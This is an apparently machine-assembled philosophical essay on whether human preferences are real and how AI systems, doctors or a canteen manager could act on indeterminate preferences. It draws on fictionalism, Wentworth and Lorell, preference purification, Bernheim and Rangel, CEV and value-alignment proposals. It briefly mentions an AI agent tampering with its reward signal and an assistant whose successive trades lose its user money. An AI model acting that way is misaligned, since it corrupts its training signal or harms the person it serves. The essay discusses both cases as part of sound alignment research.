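Toon treats pretence as a public activity with rules, like putting on a play. An actor at the end of a long tour may play a police inspector while thinking about collecting his children from school. He is still pretending to be the inspector, although he isn't imagining that he is one, and he may even believe some of his lines. This is a good example of pretence without imagination, but a less convincing example of pretence without intentions, because the actor presumably meant to go on stage. Toon can say that the actor's intention is another pattern in the actor's behaviour. Toon admits that he has no theory of pretence, and says this makes his view incomplete but not incoherent.

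A fictionalist about preferences alone can accept that beliefs and imagination are real, so most of this objection doesn't apply to her. But she still has to explain what makes the fiction useful. Saying that the office worker wants fruit is useful to the canteen manager because the manager wants to throw less fruit away. If the manager's desire is also fictional, it is hard to see why anyone should keep using the fiction. We can measure how well the fiction predicts without mentioning desires, but recommending that we keep using it seems to presuppose that someone cares about predictions. The problem is much smaller for an anti-realist who thinks only that some preferences are indeterminate. She can accept that the manager definitely prefers less waste while denying that the office worker definitely prefers either snack.

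### If it predicts so well, why call it false?

People predict each other far better than chance by talking about beliefs and desires, and predictive success is ordinarily a reason to think a theory is at least partly true. Toon replies that physicists make excellent predictions by treating planets as points with mass, and nobody concludes that such points exist. He also thinks we can infer the truth of the best explanation only if it is coherent, and he has argued that the idea of inner representations isn't.

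But physicists can explain why this fiction works. Newton proved that a uniform sphere attracts everything outside it exactly as if all its mass were at the centre, so for many purposes a planet's size doesn't matter. Fictionalists about desires need a similar explanation. The abstract of *Folk psychology as collective imagination* (2025), a commentary on Toon's book, still refers to folk psychology's "mysterious success".

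Wallace tries to show that a fiction can explain behaviour. Suppose Jason laughs when Superman gets his cape stuck in a phone booth. Something that happened only in a story explains Jason's laughter. In the same way, she suggests, it could be true according to folk psychology that Joe ran to the fridge because he believed there was beer in it. But Jason laughed because he followed the story, whereas Joe didn't consult folk psychology before he ran. Whatever moved Joe would have done so even if nobody had ever talked about beliefs.

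Kocsis and Pete (2022), in *The Sellarsian Fate of Mental Fictionalism*, argue that this difficulty is general. Fictionalists have to keep using folk psychology to explain what people do, but if they commit too strongly to its explanations, they end up close to the realists or to those who reject the theory altogether. Hutto (2013), in *Fictionalism about folk psychology*, thinks that friends of folk psychology shouldn't make the concession and would do better to show that the threats to it lack justification. If fictionalists say that patterns in behaviour explain folk psychology's success, as Toon can, then they reject only the picture of an inner list, which many realists never accepted.

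### The squirgle

In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), the alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell give predictive success a larger role. They imagine a television showing a strange object called a squirgle. The video was generated by a program written for that purpose, so no real squirgle exists. A viewer can still recognise the squirgle when it reappears, predict that a shiny spot will still be there later, and discover a scratch she hadn't noticed. Without some concept of the squirgle, the images would be much harder for her to predict. Harry Potter is a thing in the same sense, although people encounter him only on pages and screens.

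They apply this to values, which include a person's preferences about what matters to her, in four steps:

1. The brain receives reward signals, such as pleasure at a taste or disgust at a thought.
2. It treats these signals as evidence about "my values", and revises its beliefs about them by ordinary reasoning.
3. Those values don't correspond to anything else in the world. The signals are the only screen on which they appear.
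4. The values are still a thing, exactly to the extent that one can describe the signals compactly as the output of a single consistent valuation.

This differs from the usual view of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to get more reward. An agent that uses reward as evidence has no motive to tamper with the signal, because doing so would only give it bad evidence.

The last step is an empirical claim that Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge may be false. They say that if a person's reward signals don't compress in this way, a sceptic who denies that the person has values to learn about is "entirely correct". They present no measurements. The snack experiment in Amsterdam gives some reason for doubt, since people's choices for the following week depended on whether they had just eaten. But choices are only indirect evidence about reward. Compression also comes in degrees. A single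 valuation may summarise almost everything the office worker feels about comfort and agony, but much less of what she feels about snacks.

If it does succeed, the result is only loosely a kind of fictionalism, because "her reward signals fit one valuation" would be literally true, unlike the stories about Harry Potter. The account is closer to Dennett's view of patterns, applied to brain signals instead of behaviour.

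### Has she changed, or only looked more closely?

Wentworth and Lorell use the comparison to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about them. If the screen shows one squirgle for an hour and then a different one, the squirgle has changed, but if a viewer notices a feathery patch that was visible all along, only her beliefs about the squirgle have changed.

Suppose a signal in the office worker's brain records which snack felt better on each of 100 afternoons. Listing the results day by day takes 100 bits. If chocolate felt better on the first 50 days and fruit on the rest, no single ranking shortens the record, because it would be wrong half the time. Describing a switch from chocolate to fruit takes only about 7 bits for the date and a few more for the two rankings, so her values changed. If fruit felt better on all 100 days but she didn't notice until day 50, one ranking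 describes all 100 days, so her values stayed the same and she was wrong about them. Wentworth and Lorell give ageing and pregnancy as typical causes of a real change. Their example of an error is someone who thinks he values power, then finds that he is, and always would have been, too squeamish to trample on people to get it.

They treat faulty signals similarly. If the left half of the screen turns blue, a viewer blames the television, because televisions often fail that way and squirgles have never done so. Someone who feels a rush after taking a drug can likewise blame the drug. Say she thought there was a 20 per cent chance that she valued what it offers, and that it gives a rush to 95 per cent of people who do and 90 per cent of people who don't. After feeling the rush, she should put the chance at

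0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.21.

The rush is a strong feeling but very weak evidence.

### The disappointing apple

One critic rejected the idea that people learn about their values. He argued that if he tries something he expects to be excellent and finds it disappointing, he has learned about the thing, but if he turns away from something he used to value, his values have changed. He saw no need for a hidden value that stayed the same throughout.

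He is right about many cases. Someone who bites into a floury apple learns about the apple. But if an apple is exactly as crisp and sweet as she predicted and she still doesn't enjoy it, her mistake was about herself. The critic could reply that she had no attitude to such apples until she tasted one. Wentworth and Lorell's view implies only that the brain reasons as though it had values to discover. A machine whose only input was a webcam could reason about gliders in a simulated world, even though there would be no gliders for it to find.

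Rats find salt unpleasant at first and rewarding once they lack it. A reader objected that it is more illuminating to say the rats valued a balanced body all along. The reply was that the account already allows this, since "salt is good when the body is short of it" covers both periods. Under the account, values change only if two valuations would give a shorter description than one. The office worker might similarly have a single valuation on which chocolate is better when she is hungry.

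Upbringing is a less clear case. A child whose friends admire hard work may come to feel good about doing her duty, while the same child with other parents might have come to enjoy puzzles. The reader who raised this also described someone who moves and finds, a few years later, that she shares her new neighbours' politics. If a bad argument caused the shift, she can treat it as an ordinary error in reasoning. If the people around her alone caused it, and her signals now consistently fit the new opinions, Wentworth and Lorell's test implies that her values have changed. The test doesn't settle whether she should welcome the change, which was the reader's question.

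### Which signals are errors?

Some people who take a drug say they love it rather than blaming it for the rush. A commenter argued that this depends on how a person feels about the thought of herself taking the drug. She describes the craving as an intrusion if that thought is unpleasant, and as what she wants if it is pleasant. Someone whose allergy pill makes her sleepy may resent the pill early in the evening and later decide that she just wants to go to bed.

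One of the two authors replied that this fits their account, because the drug and the thought of taking it produce different rewards, so the brain can assign them different values. That is plausible, and it describes the office worker well, who enjoys chocolate but dislikes being someone who gives in to it. But even with both values measured, we still need a reason to call one of them interference.

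Another reader imagined a person who loses all her reward signals and gets a device to program new ones. She would probably try to restore her old excitement and disgust, so her values would be shaping the signals. The reply compared the brain to a messaging app that keeps its messages in a database, with copies in a faster but less reliable store. If someone wipes the database, an engineer can refill it from the copies, even though the database is the authority in normal use. But the reader pointed out that people in real life sometimes try to make the things they value more rewarding. An office worker who trains herself to enjoy fruit is using her values to correct her reward signals, which is like correcting the database from the copies when nothing has broken down.

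Another commenter distinguished three things "real" might mean here. The first is that complete knowledge of the physical world would settle what someone's values are. The second is that complete knowledge of some other world, perhaps an imaginary one, would settle it. The third is that the idea of someone's values helps with prediction, but some uncertainty about them would remain whatever anyone observed. The commenter thought the essay argues for the third, although the Harry Potter comparison suggests the second and the word "real" suggests the first.

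The authors' side accepted the third sense and defended it as normal. In a simple statistical model of a gas, the temperature determines how widely the molecules' speeds vary, and even someone who knew every speed could only estimate the temperature, with an uncertainty of about 8 per cent for a hundred molecules and 0.08 per cent for a million. A program could also store the temperature as a definite number and generate the speeds from it, so anything real in the third sense is also real in the second.

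With a gas, though, the uncertainty is too small to matter, whereas with preferences it can change which snack ranks first. People who agree about every reward signal can still disagree about whether the office worker's four o'clock craving for chocolate is an error or part of her preferences. When a reader raised this objection, the reply was that such people may start from different assumptions, which are built into their bodies, and that there may be no data that would resolve the difference. This strongly supports anti-realism, unless there is a reason to use one set of assumptions over the others. The obvious choice is the office worker's own assumptions, which would settle the matter if she had the same ones when she filled in the form as when the trolley came.

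## How to act on preferences if no version is privileged

The canteen manager still has to decide what to load on the trolley. Suppose he accepts that the office worker can be described equally well as wanting fruit but being weak-willed, or as wanting chocolate but liking to look sensible. He can't find out which snack to bring by studying her more closely. A doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient, or an engineer designing an AI system that acts for people, may be in the same position.

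### Correcting her mistakes

Many behavioural economists would correct people's choices for error and satisfy the preferences that remain. Hausman calls this preference purification. In their book *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein count a decision as bad if the person would have decided otherwise with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. A manager who puts fruit at the front of the counter can then claim to make customers better off by their own judgement.

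Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, accept that some mistakes are easy to identify. Some households buy exactly the same energy from a more expensive supplier because the tariffs are complicated, and we can reasonably assume that they would rather pay less. But we can identify this mistake because we can rank the tariffs by price, whatever anyone thinks of them. We have no similar way to rank a coffee mug against money. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a mug and various sums of money gave the mug a median value of $3.12, while students who were given the mug first and could sell it back gave it a median value of $7.12. Already owning a mug is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, so the difference looks irrational, but we can't tell from it whether $3.12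 is too low or $7.12 is too high.

To purify these prices, an economist has to assume that each student has a value for the mug that doesn't depend on how the question is asked. Infante and colleagues compare this to picturing an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that nobody has a psychological theory of how this agent would form its preferences, though they don't accuse economists of literally believing in it. Psychologists can explain why a customer takes whatever is at the front of the counter by describing what draws his attention, and calling one distribution of attention correct adds nothing to the explanation. There is also no obvious reason to expect slow, reflective thinking to rank everything by itself, as the inner agent would have to, because it probably evolved later than fast, automatic thinking and mostly supports it.

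They also ask whether removing a person's limitations would stop the arrangement of the counter from affecting his choice. Joe takes either cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. SuperReasoner has Joe's tastes, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these facts and his tastes don't determine which is better overall, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. We could insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, but then SuperReasoner would have to rank these two arbitrarily, and the manager would learn nothing about Joe from the ranking.

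The thought experiment doesn't show that Joe has such a gap. But purifying his preferences only works if he doesn't have one, and the standard theory of rational choice gives no reason to assume he doesn't.

### Savage changes his mind

Leonard Savage once purified his own preferences. The economist Maurice Allais had presented him with two choices. In the first, he preferred $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. In the second, he preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires

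u(500,000) > 0.1 u(2,500,000) + 0.89 u(500,000),

which simplifies to 0.11 u(500,000) > 0.1 u(2,500,000). The second preference requires the opposite, so nobody who maximises expected utility can have both.

Savage resolved the conflict by imagining a third choice, between $500,000 for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain money. By his own theory, he then had to prefer the 11 per cent chance in the second choice, so he reversed that preference and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, but they point out that he had only added a third inclination to the two that conflicted and decided to trust it most. Someone who felt surer about the second choice could have reversed the first. So even an expert who wants to make his preferences consistent may have more than one consistent ranking to choose from.

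Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed doing something similar for patients who can't be consulted. A doctor would use a patient's earlier answers about hypothetical treatments to estimate how much weight the patient gives each probability, then replace those weights with the true probabilities. This would make sense if the patient had misjudged the odds, but a patient who has just read that a treatment fails 1 per cent of the time doesn't think it fails 5 per cent of the time. He may care more about the step from 99 per cent to certainty than the step from 10 to 11 per cent.

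Infante and colleagues would also let the doctor tidy the patient's answers, but for a different reason. To use his model, an economist who maps unemployment may have to give a single home address to someone with two homes. The choice is somewhat arbitrary, and he doesn't claim to have discovered where the person really lives. Infante and colleagues call this regularisation. A doctor who needs a consistent ranking can likewise construct one, as long as she doesn't tell the family that she has found out what the patient truly wanted.

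### Joe at the counter and Joe at the mirror

Hausman (2016), in *On the Econ within*, questions this critique. He thinks we can sometimes tell what a person prefers without imagining a rational agent inside them. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that health and appearance matter more to Joe than sweets do, and that Joe would therefore really rather have the fruit.

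Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in a reply also titled *‘On the Econ within’*, add that Joe cares about small pleasures too, and thinks people can be too rigid about their resolutions. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror and isn't hungry, but at the counter he would be just as sorry to find that he had brought only enough money for fruit. His answer to which of these moods represents his true self may depend on where we ask him.

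This answers Hausman only if Joe sometimes regrets eating cake and sometimes regrets passing it up. If someone regrets every cake he eats and never regrets missing one, we have much better evidence that he wants the fruit. How many people are like that is an empirical question that neither side's example settles.

A defender of purification could also avoid the inner agent, and any claim about how Joe thinks, by defining Joe's purified preferences as those of a coherent person who is otherwise as much like Joe as possible. But suppose Joe plans to stay healthy, believes that this means taking the fruit, and intends to take the cake. He can become coherent by changing just one attitude, either dropping the intention to take the cake or dropping the plan to stay healthy. To prefer one change to the other, we would need a further reason, such as the fact that health is generally good for people,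 which is not a fact about Joe's preferences.

### What people would want after reflection

A more ambitious proposal is to ask what a person would want if they knew much more and had thought for much longer. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". He starts with someone who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense he wants box B, and a helpful friend would hand it to him.

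Extending this to a person's basic values is harder, because the values she ends up with may depend on the order in which she hears the arguments. Suppose the office worker spends a year thinking about food with a doctor and a chef. If the doctor speaks first, she comes to see food as fuel and finds the chef frivolous. If the chef speaks first, she comes to see meals as one of the main pleasures of life and finds the doctor joyless. Both versions of her have heard the same arguments, know the same facts, and are content with their conclusions. Ten arguments can be heard in 3,628,800 different orders. We could ask her which order she would like, but her answer might depend on when we ask.

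A realist about reasons can say that one version of the office worker has gone wrong, even if she can't tell. If there are no facts about reasons, her two stable end points are a reason to doubt that reflection reveals what she wanted all along. Yudkowsky's plan partly allows for this, since he wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they diverge. That makes his proposal safer but less informative. If every path of reflection leads the office worker to avoid agony but only half lead her to choose fruit, the AI would protect her from agony and not interfere with her choice of snack.

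### Ranking only what she never contradicts

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, apply a similar idea to the choices people actually make, without asking what lies behind them. Let X be a set of options and d the circumstances that might affect a choice without mattering to how good the options are, such as their order on a menu. C(X, d) contains whatever the person is willing to choose from X in those circumstances. Then x is better than y for her, written x P* y, if

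y is not in C(X, d) for any X that contains both x and y, and any d.

In words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

The office worker chose fruit over chocolate on the form but chocolate over fruit at the trolley, so the rule ranks neither snack above the other. But if she always takes a snack when either is available, the rule ranks both above nothing. In that case, the manager should bring her a snack, though the rule doesn't determine which one.

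P* never ranks options in a cycle, even when a person's choices between pairs form one. The buyer in the earlier example preferred car X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X when she compared them in pairs. Suppose she buys X when all three are for sale. P* then ranks X above Y and Y above Z, but it leaves X and Z unranked because she has chosen each when the other was available. In a cycle, every option would rank below another, so she couldn't choose any of them when offered the whole group, and Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something. They also proved that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer pairs.

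One might try to rank the snacks by treating "fruit chosen a week ahead" and "fruit chosen now" as different options, as in the discussion of Arrow's rule. This makes her consistent, but it is no help to the manager. If who chooses a snack and when are part of what it is, then a snack the manager chooses is something new, and none of her own choices are evidence about it. (Hunger is a different matter. Bernheim and Rangel count how hungry someone is when she eats as part of the option. The office worker might want chocolate if she turns out to be hungry and fruit if not, and the form gave her no way to ask for that.)

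Asking her which of her choices should count doesn't help either. If she answers before the trolley arrives, she is judging from a distance, as she did on the form, and if she answers at the trolley, she is judging in the heat of the moment. Her willingness to pay a pound for a trolley without chocolate is strong evidence that she means what she ticks, but it isn't an independent reason to side with the form, because she makes that choice from a distance too.

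The word "never" also makes the rule fragile, because one mistaken choice can break it. American visitors to London sometimes look left, see no cars, and step in front of one coming from the right. Taken literally, the rule implies that waiting on the kerb is not better for them than stepping out, because they stepped out when they could have waited. Bernheim and Rangel would therefore ignore choices that people make while misperceiving their options, and would accept a simple test of knowledge or a brain scan as evidence of the misperception. This brings back purification, but in a more modest form than Thaler and Sunstein's, because it depends on what the pedestrian believed about the traffic rather than what an ideal version of him would want. The office worker sees both snacks correctly, so the manager has no such reason to ignore either of her choices.

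The manager's difficulty is partly logical. *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* distinguishes approaches that require what is good for a person to be independent of context from those that rely on consumer sovereignty, roughly the principle that her own choices determine what is good for her. He can't fully respect both principles, because if what is good for her always matched what she chose, it would change between the form and the trolley. Bernheim and Rangel reduce the conflict by not requiring a complete ranking.

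### Letting her choose

Robert Sugden, a critic of purification, proposed in 2004 that economists judge an arrangement by what people can get if they want it, rather than by whether it satisfies their preferences. By this opportunity criterion, a trolley with both snacks is better for the office worker than one with only fruit. The manager doesn't have to know which snack the worker prefers, or whether she has a preference.

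This fits Infante and colleagues' suggestion that we think of citizens as being in charge and of officials, like the manager, as their agents. Economists often write instead as though they were advising a benevolent planner who decides what would be best for everyone. A citizen may know that the layout of a counter affects what she picks for lunch and still want her agents to respect her choice.

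The criterion is less helpful when the trolley has room for only one snack, because neither "fruit" nor "chocolate" includes the other, whereas "fruit and chocolate" includes both. More options can also be a burden. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but is overwhelmed by thirty flavours and takes none, even though thirty give her more opportunity.

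The office worker who would pay to keep chocolate off the trolley raises a harder problem. If the manager sells her this service, he adds an option on the first Monday and removes one on the second. Sugden favours the standpoint of someone who accepts responsibility for all her choices, past and future, and so doesn't want to prevent any of them. That is an attractive ideal, but someone who gives a friend her cigarettes to hide doesn't share it. To overrule her for the sake of opportunity, Sugden would need to explain why her later self's freedom matters more than her present self's.

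A standard based on opportunity also can't guide those whose job is to decide for someone else. An unconscious patient can't choose among options, and an AI assistant that asked its user to approve every step would be of little use.

### Adding up the parts

Armstrong accepts that behaviour doesn't determine what a person wants, but he thinks an AI could still construct something good enough to act on. In a 2019 research agenda, he proposed starting with partial preferences, the comparisons people make in their mental models. The office worker might imagine two afternoons, identical except for the snack, and judge one of them better. The AI would collect many such judgements, weight them, and combine them into a utility function. Where the judgements conflict, it would use her meta-preferences (her preferences about her own preferences) as a guide.

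Suppose her concern for her health favours fruit by 3 and her love of sugar favours chocolate by 4. If the AI simply adds these up, chocolate wins by 1. But she wishes her cravings had less influence on her, so the AI halves their weight, and fruit wins by 3 to 2.

But she might have different meta-preferences at four o'clock. If she then thinks she worries too much about her health and wants that worry to count for half, chocolate wins by 4 to 1.5. A third level of preferences could conflict in the same way, which is the regress Bernheim and Rangel found in choices about choices.

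Armstrong can accept this more easily than a purifier can, because he doesn't claim that the result was in her all along. His proposal is closer to regularisation, except that the person has a say in how the AI tidies her preferences. He aims for an adequate result, not a uniquely correct one. Whether that is enough depends on how much the possible results differ. The choice of which weight to halve affects her snack, which hardly matters. If small changes in the weights led to very different lives, it would be little comfort that each came from her own judgements.

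### When the models disagree

Steiner's version of Goodhart's law is mainly a warning about such large differences. Since he denies that there are True Values to check a measure against, he compares rival models of a person with each other. These models may roughly agree about ordinary situations, but an AI that does whatever one model scores highest is likely to end up in a situation that the others score badly.

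In this invented example, each model gives a score to what the manager might bring:

| What he brings | "Wants fruit, but weak-willed" | "Wants chocolate, but posing" |
|---|---|---|
| Only fruit | 10 | 1 |
| Only chocolate | 1 | 10 |
| Both, with the fruit in front | 7 | 7 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |

If he maximises the score on one model, he does almost as badly as possible on the other. Bringing both snacks scores well on both models, though it isn't the best choice on either.

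This is sensible advice, but it depends on which models he consults and how he compares their scores. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, so he could multiply the second column by 100 without changing what that model implies about her. The average would then favour bringing only chocolate. He could also add a model with the signs reversed, which fits her behaviour as well as the first but on which bringing nothing is best. If he wanted to avoid doing badly on any model, he would then bring an empty trolley. So he needs a way to exclude silly models and put the rest on a common scale, and her behaviour alone doesn't provide one. For the first task, Steiner relies on human standards of reasonable interpretation, which are vague but good enough to exclude the reversed model.

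### Standards for a role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different aim. They argue that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. In the canteen, the standards might require an ordering system to be honest about ingredients, not to wait until people are hungry to advertise, and to let them change an order. The office worker could agree to these standards both when filling in the form and when standing at the trolley, and so could colleagues with quite different tastes.

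Later work has tried to make the idea practical. Sydney Levine and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, argue in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) that AI systems should approximate the agreements the affected parties would reach. Since nobody can negotiate every decision, they suggest using shortcuts, with more careful reasoning when the stakes justify it.

These proposals still depend on preferences, because what people would agree to depends partly on what they want. They help if people's preferences about general rules are more stable than their preferences about snacks. This seems plausible for a rule against lying, but less so for a rule about whether an assistant should hold its user to her resolutions, since she would agree to different terms when planning than when snacking. Some roles also raise the original problem. For example, part of a doctor's duty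 to an unconscious patient is to do what the patient would have wanted.

### Should people stop saying "human values"?

Writers on AI often avoid choosing between these proposals by saying that a system should follow "human values". *Don’t use the phrase “human values”* asks them to specify what they mean, which could be their own preferences, the ones most people share, the ones people would have after reflection, the ones that stay the same over time, or whatever is morally good.

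*The Ambiguity of “Human Values” Is a Feature, Not a Bug*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in November 2025, defends the phrase "human values" on two grounds. First, a vague term keeps the conversation on what the author considers the main difficulty, which is to understand minds and point them reliably at any target at all. The author finds that as soon as anyone names a specific target for AI, newcomers start arguing about whether it is the right one. Second, the author uses "values" as a placeholder for something in people that isn't the same as their preferences, morals, goals or feelings, and hopes to define it properly later.

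The first reason is good for an engineer working on how to steer AI systems, but not for someone who has to choose what to steer them toward, because the items on the critic's list lead to different snacks. On the form, the office worker prefers fruit, her preferences after reflection may depend on who spoke first, and the only snack preference she keeps all week is to have one. The second reason is a fair description of unfinished research, and scientists have often used a word before they could define it. But a placeholder is useful only if it turns out to stand for one thing. An anti-realist expects several equally good candidates, in which case the vague term hides a choice that somebody will eventually make for other people.

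### Can anyone serve her badly?

Realists object to every approach that does without a true preference. If there is no fact about what the office worker wants, there seems to be no fact about whether the manager has served her well. He could bring whatever he likes and then adopt a model on which it was just what she wanted.

Anti-realists can answer that some cases are still clear. If a helper brings a woman a banana with broken glass in it, she is worse off on every reasonable model of her preferences, so it is true that he has served her badly. The same goes for selling a household the same electricity at a higher price. On this view, the helper serves her well if he does well on all the reasonable models and badly if he does badly on all of them. When the models disagree, there is no answer to whether he served her well. A realist who accepts gaps in people's preferences has to say much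 the same about the gaps.

The realist may reply that this argument depends entirely on the word "reasonable", since the sign-reversed model implies that she wants the glass. Anti-realists do need to exclude that model. If they do so by appealing to what wanting something is, they have conceded that some claims about her preferences are true whichever model anyone picks. This is a real concession, but it does little damage to their position if they were only ever anti-realists about the disputed cases.

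In those cases the manager can still do wrong. Suppose he makes more money on chocolate, so he decides that the office worker's choice at the trolley shows what she really wants. Both models fit her, so his interpretation isn't false, but he has used the gap in her preferences for his own benefit. He would also wrong her if he replaced the fruit she ordered and didn't tell her. We can explain why both acts are wrong by what he owes her, without settling which snack she prefers.

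A well-meaning helper can still harm someone through a series of small decisions. Suppose a student values a bottle of wine at anywhere from $5 to $30, depending on which number someone mentions first. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, the wine is neither better nor worse for her than $20, and neither better nor worse than $10. An AI assistant might therefore buy the wine with $20 of her money and later sell it for $10. Neither trade made her clearly worse off, but together they lost her $10 that, on any reasonable model, she would rather have kept. To avoid this, the assistant has to compare the result of each trade with everything she could have kept, not only with what she had just before it.
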